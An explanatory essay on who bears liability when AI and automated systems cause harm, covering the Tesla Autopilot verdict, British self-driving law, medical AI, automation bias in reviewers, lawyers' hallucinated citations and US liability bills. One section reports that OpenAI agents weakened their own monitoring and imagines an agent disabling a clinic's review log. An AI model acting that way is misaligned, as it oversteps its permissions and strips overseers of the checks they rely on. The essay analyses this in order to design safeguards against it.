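Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and Tesla says the driver is responsible for supervising it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

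McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who then took Tesla to trial in a federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to check that they were watching. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about the system's limits and that its marketing encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he accepted that he was responsible for driving safely.

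In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal.

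The case shows that telling users to pay attention gives a maker little protection from liability. The jury accepted that McGee was mostly to blame but still held Tesla liable, because Tesla could have limited where Autopilot worked and monitored drivers more closely. Mercedes did both with Drive Pilot. A developer that requires doctors to check every summary but lets them sign after four seconds would face a similar argument, although one verdict under Florida law doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

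The parties also disputed the crash data. The car had sent data to Tesla soon after the crash, but Tesla said for years that it couldn't find them. An expert the plaintiffs hired eventually recovered the data from the car's computer. Logs can help an injured person only if someone other than the maker can get them.

### Britain pays the victim first

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility by law. Before a car can count as self-driving, a company must get government authorization for it and become its *authorized self-driving entity*, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. This company will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be in good financial standing, which is sensible because many British insulation installers closed before repairing their work.

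The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. They remain responsible for other things, such as having insurance and wearing a seat belt. To hand back control, the car issues a *transition demand*, which gives them a set period to take over. The immunity lasts until they take control or the period ends, and the car must be able to cope safely if they don't respond. If the period were ten seconds, as it is for Drive Pilot, a driver still putting down a book in the sixth second would be immune.

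This immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, who is entitled to £500,000. The cyclist collects this from the insurer without having to prove that the software was defective, and keeps it even if the insurer later loses its case against the carmaker.

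The 2018 Act also deals with owners who make forbidden software changes or fail to install an update they should know is safety-critical. The policy can exclude the owner's own injuries and let the insurer recover from the owner what it paid to others, but only if the owner's lapse directly caused the accident. Under this causal-link rule, the insurer pays an injured cyclist whether or not the lapse caused the accident.

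The second stage is the weak point because an insurer can recover its money from the carmaker only by showing that the carmaker was legally responsible. British product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover software on its own. If insurers usually fail, car owners will bear the cost through their premiums, and carmakers will have less reason to prevent accidents. Regulators can still fine an authorized entity or suspend its authorization, however. Insurers can also better afford experts than injured cyclists can, and can compare many accidents involving the same software.

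The system is not yet fully in force. The government aims to complete it in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The Act will also make it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. One of the complaints against Tesla was about this kind of marketing.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

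LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in 2018.

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its autonomous system's diagnoses when clinics use the system as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should do both. The directions limit the system to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and they require an approved camera and a trained operator. The software checks the quality of the photographs and gives no diagnosis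 if it is too poor. The clinic is still responsible for its own mistakes, such as forgetting to tell a patient about a referral.

A maker that accepts liability for diagnoses doesn't necessarily pay for every wrong one. In the 900-patient trial behind the FDA's decision, the system detected about 87 percent of patients who had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, it would miss about 13 of every 100 and tell them to return in a year. Someone who lost vision during that year would probably still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the maker could reply that the system was as accurate as the FDA had expected.

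The promise is more useful to the clinic, because a family doctor who can't read retinal images has good reason to refuse a system that leaves them liable for its conclusions. The promise also suits the product, because a maker can hardly rely on the learned intermediary doctrine when it sells the test to clinics with nobody to interpret the images.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier groups such as controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. The system asks the patient about their health and medicines, then renews the prescription, or passes the case to a physician if it is uncertain or finds a safety concern. The state waived rules that would have blocked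 the trial.

Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class on its own. This review should reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious error in 1.2 percent of renewals, physicians would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in the first 250, though the AI would make about 120 over 10,000 renewals. Physicians would have to keep checking a sample of later cases to detect a problem of this size reliably.

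Doctronic reported before the trial that its AI's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but renewing prescriptions is a different task, and agreement with a physician doesn't show that patients did well afterward.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, and it deals with patients directly. A patient who received a dangerous prescription renewal could sue Doctronic, and the policy could pay the damages up to its limit. The state sets the conditions and can end the trial if Doctronic breaks them. This arrangement avoids most of the disputes that a conditional guarantee can cause, but only because there is no separate deployer to blame.

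### What these makers control

| | Drive Pilot | BYD's city driving | British law | LumineticsCore | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises to pay | Mercedes, for faults in its technology | BYD | The car's insurer, which can then pursue the carmaker | Digital Diagnostics | Doctronic, with a malpractice insurer |
| What the other party must do | Stay ready and take over when asked | Pass a test and supervise the car | Install critical updates and leave the software alone | Use the right camera on suitable patients | Answer the AI's questions accurately |
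| Who checks | The car, using its cameras and logs | BYD's technical department | The insurer, or a court in a dispute | The software checks the images, and the clinic checks the rest | Physicians at first; the AI refers uncertain cases |
| If the other party fails | The driver may be liable | The owner falls back on ordinary insurance | The insurer may recover from the owner if the failure caused the accident | The clinic may be liable | The patient's claim may be weaker |
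| What an injured outsider can recover | Damages from the driver, the owner or Mercedes | Damages from the driver, which BYD or an insurer funds | Damages from the insurer, without proving a defect | Damages from the maker or clinic, after proving fault or a defect | Damages from Doctronic, on similar proof |

The developer of a general-purpose model would find most of these promises much harder to make. Digital Diagnostics could measure how often its product misses one disease in photographs from an approved camera. A company whose model writes gardening articles, summarizes patient records and answers legal questions can't estimate the cost of errors in the same way, because it doesn't know how each customer will use the model or how much harm an error could cause.

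Drive Pilot also monitors both the road and the driver's eyes, whereas a model developer usually sees only the text that the customer sends. If the clinic's software fails to send the page with the penicillin allergy, the model can't detect the omission. The developer can log the summary that the model returned, but not whether the doctor compared that summary with the file, unless the clinic's software reports this.

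For the same reason, the model's developer can enforce fewer limits. A model can refuse a request for a diagnosis, but it can't confirm that the person asking is a trained nurse or that a doctor will review the answer. The company that builds the clinic's tool on top of the model can enforce more, for example by blocking any summary that lacks an allergy list. That company is therefore better placed than the developer to guarantee the summaries, but it may be small and have little money. If it uses Microsoft's service, it may also have to cover Microsoft's losses when a patient sues.

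Tighter limits make a guarantee cheaper to offer but also make the product less useful. Mercedes limited Drive Pilot so strictly that too few people wanted it. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot much more widely, and its failure to restrict the system became part of the case against the company.

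## Human review as the required safeguard: does it work, and who is blamed

The developer of a language model can enforce few limits in software, so it is likely to require the deployer to have a person check the output. Human review is easy to write into a contract and seems to suit almost any task. But reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. If they miss many errors, it matters a great deal who pays for those errors.

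### Programmers who were sure they had checked

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the check but contained a planted error, which participants could find only by reading the code closely or running their own tests. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

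Participants caught 28 of 71 hidden errors, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance is therefore poor evidence that the output is fine.

The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. When they caught it, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A contract that measured review by counting clicks could penalize the most careful reviewers.

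After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the catch rate rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain part of the rise. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught 50 percent of hidden errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven is a small sample, but the result is worrying for tools that are usually right, because their reviewers rarely see a failure.

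### Doctors who followed wrong advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older model. Those who also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning did best and were 12 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone.

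The model's advice improved radiologists' diagnoses overall, but they often failed to catch its mistakes. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 percent of the time, whether they saw its reasoning or only a brief answer. Among those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, 63 to 80 percent gave the model's wrong first choice. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without help, so these figures overstate the model's influence. Still, seeing the reasoning doesn't seem to have made wrong answers easier to spot than seeing only a brief answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

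Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice on six cases and scored 84.9 percent on average. The other half received advice with errors planted in three of the cases and scored 73.3 percent. The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases, so they were probably not short of time. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

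It may be better to redesign the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A clinic could show the patient's allergy list beside the summary instead of three screens away.

Reviewers could also commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did this. Members of the general public then switched to wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, and West Point cadets at a rate of 3.9 percent. These rates are far lower than the radiologists', but the task was different and every participant answered first, so the study can't show how much answering first helped.

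### Where review clearly helped

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical AI from Google. General cardiologists judged that 6.5 percent of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or invented information. They identified most of these, and cardiologists working with the AI made fewer errors overall.

Human review has also worked on clinical notes. *For the record*, a survey of research on tools that draft these notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The missing penicillin allergy is such an omission.

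In another trial, pathologists used an AI to read lung samples (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026)). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In all three studies, the reviewers were skilled in the task or could compare the output with the original material. This is a reason to be optimistic about review in a clinic where doctors have the patient's file open and have time to look at it.

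### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its maker at the expense of the nearest human.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was plainly careless, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a system that rarely needed help, a task people do badly.

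The person overseeing an automated system doesn't always take all the blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury assigned a third of the fault to the carmaker. But a contract can shift the developer's share back to the deployer and its reviewers, either by making the deployer cover the developer's losses or by treating every missed error as a failure of review.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to rules that require human oversight, such as the EU's rule for high-risk AI. He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these rules require, so the rules legitimize flawed tools without fixing them. For example, a hospital might reject a summarizing tool that often omits allergies, but buy it once the vendor promises that a doctor will check every summary. Green wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

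One reply is that organizations can design review to suit what people do well. Htin agrees that many laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the human can intervene, but would make deployers legally responsible for designing the job properly. Deployers might have judges write down their reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score, or train staff on examples of the system failing. The experiments on programmers and doctors suggest that such changes could matter.

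Another reply is that someone has to remain answerable to the patient. A doctor who could never be blamed for a bad summary would have less reason to read it, and the developer isn't there to notice that the patient looks unwell. This argument is persuasive if doctors are answerable for making a reasonable check rather than for every error they miss. Green's demand for evidence also fits with a conditional guarantee, because a developer that requires review could require proof that the review catches errors.

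### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with an AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that used two invented malpractice cases to test how more than 1,300 mock jurors assign blame. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors knew how often it was wrong. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives more exact figures from the same study.

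| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and jurors knew how often its all-clear results were wrong | 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |
| It found the bleed, but half of its alarms were false | 49% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but looked much worse when the AI had been right. This gives doctors a reason to go along with an AI's alarm even when they think it is false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that patients then face extra tests and worry. Review is required so that doctors check the AI independently, and they are no longer doing that if they defer to it to avoid blame.

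The results also give the clinic a good reason to ask the developer for error rates, which help doctors decide what to check and might help them in court.

Jurors also seem to care whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The extra reading could therefore help a deployer defend itself even if it caught no additional bleeds.

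These jurors read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial. They also judged only the radiologist, so the studies don't show how much they would have blamed the AI's developer.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have dealt with many cases in which lawyers failed to check AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has built a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), compared with about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

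Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, and some ended with only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October. Of these, 158 listed a sum of money, including awards of the other side's costs. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204. A federal appeals court also suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months, and a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the opponents' costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

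None of the orders that Vaquill describes required an AI developer to pay. Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, even if the lawyer used an AI tool made for legal research. In one 2026 case, the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that errors remain possible with tools from trusted legal providers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. A lawyer who wanted the developer to share the cost would have to make a separate claim, probably under a contract. Charlotin's database wouldn't necessarily record such a claim, so a developer may have paid privately without the payment appearing there.

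Lawyers are a weaker example of the moral crumple zone than the Uber driver, because a lawyer who doesn't look up a citation has skipped a reliable check that takes only a few minutes. But the blame can still fall on one person rather than on the organization. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief that misdescribed real cases. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, which already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. The rules didn't prevent the error, but they may have helped protect the firm.

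Cases have begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, though the recent figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, developers' improvements have done more to reduce cases than the threat of sanctions has.

### When the model weakens the safeguard

A deployer can also lose a safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This happened inside OpenAI, so there was no dispute with a customer.

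Suppose the clinic uses an AI agent to maintain its software. A technician asks it to tidy up the summarizing tool, and the agent switches off the log of doctors' reviews, which the guarantee requires the clinic to keep on. A week later, a summary omits a penicillin allergy, and the patient sues.

The summarizing tool's developer would argue that the clinic broke the condition, because the agent was working for the clinic with access the clinic had given it. OpenAI's terms, for example, make users responsible for what their agents do. The clinic would reply that nobody there asked for the log to be switched off, and that the tendency to misread instructions came from the model. If a different company made the agent, the developer could add that it controlled neither the agent nor the model.

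The parties could settle this in advance by making the condition about access. The clinic would have to deny the agent permission to change the log, and have a separate system alert a person if new entries stopped appearing. If the clinic did both and the agent still got around the restriction, the agent's developer should bear the loss, because only that developer can train the model not to do so. If the clinic gave the agent full access for convenience, or ignored the alert, it would be fair to say the clinic had broken the condition. Both requirements are easy to check, so they suit a conditional guarantee much better than a promise to "supervise the agent appropriately".

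### Two ways to write the condition

The clinic's guarantee could require that a human review the tool's output without defining what counts as review. *Regulating the drafting fiction* reports a similar weakness in official guidance on AI scribes, which treats verification by clinicians as the central safeguard but doesn't define it consistently. Clinicians also interpret the task differently. In the survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, they said they verified an average of 70 percent of AI-drafted content.

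A stricter condition could specify how much time reviewers have and how many errors they must catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the time constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each, and C is the reviewers' available time. If the clinic produces 40 summaries a day and each takes two minutes to review, its doctors need 80 minutes a day for review. If they have only 20 minutes, they can't review every summary properly, even if the contract requires it.

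Two minutes should be enough for a doctor to check a summary's allergies, medicines and diagnoses against the file, but not to reread the whole file. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of just over seven minutes to read a simulated record that GPT-4 summarized in 16 seconds. Requiring doctors to reread every file would remove most of the reason for buying the tool.

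The strict condition might therefore limit each doctor to 30 summaries an hour, have an independent tester plant 50 errors a year, and require the doctors to catch at least 35 of them. Suppose the clinic produces 10,000 summaries a year, an hour of a clinician's time costs $120, and preparing and removing each planted error takes half an hour. Assume that doctors under the loose condition sign each summary after four seconds.

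| | "A human reviews outputs" | Caseload limit, planted errors and a catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer can verify | That someone signed each summary | How many summaries each doctor reviewed per hour, and how many test errors they caught |
| What remains uncertain | Whether anyone read the summaries | Whether doctors catch real errors as often as planted ones |
| Time spent on review | 11 hours a year | 333 hours a year |
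| Cost of review | $1,300 | $40,000 |
| Cost of testing | Nothing | $3,200 |
| If a missing allergy reaches a patient | The two sides argue about whether the doctor really reviewed the summary | The developer pays, provided the clinic kept to the limit and passed the tests |

The last row shows the main advantage of the strict condition. Even good reviewers miss some errors, and under a required catch rate the developer pays for those errors instead of citing the injury as evidence of poor review.

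The pass mark has to allow for luck. A team that catches 80 percent of errors on average would catch at least 40 out of 50 only about 58 percent of the time, so a good clinic would often fail if the pass mark were 40. If the pass mark were 35, the same team would pass about 97 percent of the time, and a team that catches only half of errors would almost never pass.

The planted errors should also resemble real ones and include omissions. Otherwise, doctors could pass by spotting obvious errors and still fail to notice that an allergy was left out. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a study that used planted errors, cautions that such tests measure detection under stress rather than how often errors occur in practice. The tester has to be independent because the developer would benefit from planting errors that nobody could catch, and the clinic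 from planting easy ones. The software must also remove each planted error before anyone treats a patient based on it.

The strict condition costs about $42,000 a year more than the loose one. Even if strict review catches 80 percent of serious errors and four-second signing catches none, the strict condition saves money only if unreviewed errors would cost more than about $52,000 a year. In the earlier example, those errors cost $10,000 a year and the clinic spent $2,000 on review. That buys six seconds of a doctor's time for each of 10,000 summaries. A developer that wants real review may therefore have to help pay for it by lowering the tool's price.

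The clinic could also review fewer summaries, but whether it should depends on how often the tool is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers and assumed that a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours, so checking everything was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent. A system that is good at identifying its own doubtful answers might need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

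If the clinic applied the strict condition only to the 1,000 summaries a year that doctors use when prescribing a new drug, review and testing would cost about $7,200. If nearly all of the $10,000 risk came from those summaries, catching 80 percent of the errors would save almost $8,000, just enough to make the condition worthwhile. The developer could check the catch rate each year with 50 test errors, without waiting for a patient to be hurt.

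## Bills and laws: what developers may shift to deployers

A clinic and a developer can use a contract to divide only the losses that the law lets them divide. Legislatures can change how much a developer owes an injured patient and ban contract terms that pass the cost to the deployer. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed shifting liability both toward developers and away from them, but none of the bills described here has become law. The European Union has two laws on the subject, and the one on compensation covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

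### The American dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI would be safest if its makers were "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. In October a new White House task force warned companies to disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm.

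This policy relies on courts to work out who is liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that courts have few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent goes wrong, or how careful a developer has to be. The developer and the deployer both shape what an agent does. The main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody might be liable.

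In March, the administration had seemed less supportive of developer liability. Its National Policy Framework for AI recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The Fulcrum reports that the framework also urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for what their models do unprompted, while criminals are liable for their own use of the models.

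But many cases fall in between. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, points out that a model's output depends on both its design and the user's input, so it can be hard to separate a design failure from a user's misconduct. Tran thinks that if Congress adopts the framework, states may stick to narrow rules, such as requiring companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol. A developer could challenge a broader duty, such as continuous monitoring, as a penalty for what users did.

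A clinic whose doctors sign AI summaries without reading them is another such case. Careless treatment is unlawful in the sense that a patient can sue over it, but few people would call the clinic's conduct unlawful use of a model.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate that June. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its AI product's errors when a *learned professional*, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. That immunity goes further than the learned-intermediary doctrine, which doesn't protect drug makers against design defect claims.

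To qualify, the developer would have to publish a *model card* describing the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations at least as rigorously as its competitors do. It would also have to publish the *model specification*, the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts and guidance for human raters. It could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to explain each redaction. Finally, it would have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. PYMNTS describes this disclosure as being for the physicians, attorneys and engineers who use the tools.

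The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Many of the forfeiture clauses that developers write for their customers are stricter than this causal-link rule.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its diagnostic tool misses blood clots in young patients' lungs. If the tool misses a clot on 20 March, the developer is still immune. If it misses one on 15 April and the developer still hasn't disclosed the problem in the documents, the patient can sue but must show that an update would have prevented the injury. Michelle Himes had to prove something similar about the warnings for electroconvulsive therapy.

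The immunity doesn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer that knew about the missed clots and kept quiet while patients died would probably be reckless, but one that tested too little to notice them would probably be only negligent and so would keep its immunity.

All of these conditions bind the developer. The bill doesn't require the clinic to test the tool, keep logs or give doctors enough time to review its output. Its closest provision to a deployment safeguard is the definition of a learned professional, who must have a license, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise "independent professional judgment when using tools, including artificial intelligence products".

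It is unclear whether a doctor who approves the product's output without reading it still counts as a learned professional under this definition. The patient would argue that nobody exercised judgment, so no learned professional used the product and the developer isn't immune. The developer would reply that the definition depends on what kind of person the user is, not on what they did in a particular case. The words "when using tools" support the patient, but the rest of the definition is about the person's qualifications and duties, which supports the developer.

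The answer would strongly affect supervision. Under the patient's interpretation, a developer would risk its immunity whenever doctors stopped reviewing the AI's output, so it would have a strong reason to find out whether they do. Under the developer's interpretation, it could keep supplying a clinic that it knew reviewed nothing without losing immunity, unless a court considered that reckless.

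The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Congress had not passed it by 1 December 2025, the start date in its text.

### The AI LEAD Act: product liability for developers

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, including physical injury, financial loss, and serious emotional distress. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, and breaking an express warranty. They would also be strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

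In a design claim, the plaintiff would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific flaw if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes didn't fully explain this one. This would help plaintiffs like those in Mello and Guha's study who could show that software had failed but not why.

A deployer would not be liable under the bill merely for using the product. It would be liable as a developer if it intentionally misused the product contrary to its intended use, or if it made a *substantial modification*, which is a deliberate change to the product's purpose or design that the developer neither authorized nor could reasonably have anticipated.

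Few of the lapses that would break a conditional guarantee would meet this test. If the developer gave the clinic a switch for the allergy prompt, the developer presumably anticipated that the clinic might turn it off. Sending a usage report late doesn't change the product. A doctor who skims a summary is careless but probably isn't intentionally misusing the tool, although a manager who orders doctors to stop reviewing summaries might be.

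The bill would also bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out particular courts or procedures, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm its product caused. A disclaimer that makes the user responsible for every clinical decision would probably be unenforceable. The fate of a $300,000 cap is less clear, because the bill doesn't define "unreasonably". That sum is five times the annual price of a $60,000 tool, but much less than a serious injury can cost.

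A deployer that had neither modified nor misused the product could ask the court to dismiss the claims against it, as long as the developer was a party to the case and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay what the developer would have owed. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but would recover little from a bankrupt company.

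According to the sponsors' summary, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, the bill uses liability to encourage safe design and doesn't prescribe particular development steps. This is close to Bessent's position. BillTrack50 listed no action on the bill after the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

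### One misdiagnosis under both bills

Suppose a 28-year-old patient has a blood clot in the lung, but the diagnostic tool suggests a pulled muscle. The doctor agrees and sends the patient home. The patient survives with permanent damage, which a jury values at $1 million.

| What happened | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's documents were up to date, and the doctor considered the suggestion | The developer is immune | The developer is liable if the patient proves a defect or carelessness |
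| The developer had known about missed clots for two months and had not updated its documents | The developer loses its immunity if an update would have prevented the harm | The patient can also claim that the warnings were inadequate |
| The doctor approved the suggestion unread | The parties dispute whether a learned professional used the tool | The developer can still be liable for a defect if such carelessness was foreseeable |
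| The clinic had retrained the tool in a way the developer could not have anticipated | The clinic may itself count as a developer and need its own model card | The clinic is liable as a developer if the change altered the tool's purpose or design |
| The developer had gone bankrupt | No difference if it was immune | The clinic may have to pay what the developer would have owed |

Under either bill, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice under state law. The AI LEAD Act overrides state law only where the two conflict, so a clinic that left the federal case under that bill would still need insurance.

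The RISE Act's immunity would also shift the developer's share of the damages to the patient or the doctor's side. Suppose a patient's damages are $1 million, and a jury would put 70 percent of the fault on the doctor and 30 percent on the developer. States differ on whether a jury may assign fault to someone who is immune. If the jury may, and each defendant pays only its own share, the patient collects $700,000 and bears the other $300,000. If it may not, the doctor's side pays the full $1 million, including the part for an error that only the developer could have prevented.

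The AI LEAD Act gives the developer a better reason to fix the tool than the RISE Act does, because each missed clot could cost the developer money. The RISE Act mainly encourages the developer to describe the problem, which helps if doctors read the description and can act on it, but doesn't fully substitute for a tool that misses fewer clots.

### When liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits also makes developers less willing to investigate their models' risks and disclose what they find. Thorough testing can show that a company was careful, but it gives plaintiffs' lawyers evidence that the model causes harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages.

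Suppose the developer suspects that its tool misses clots in young patients, and a study to find out would cost $50,000. If the study confirms the suspicion, patients the tool has already harmed can use the results at trial, and without those results they may be unable to prove anything. The RISE Act would reduce the developer's fear of producing such evidence by protecting developers that disclose failures. But its 30-day reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" the failure, so a developer that avoids looking may never have to report anything.

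Companies that sell cars or chemicals face a similar temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products and report problems. Ramakrishnan thinks the effect is more worrying for AI, because no comparable regulator exists and society depends on developers to understand the risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in cyber insurance, where investigation findings stay hidden because they could be evidence of negligence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), workshop participants suggested safe harbors for those who disclose a risk before a fix exists.

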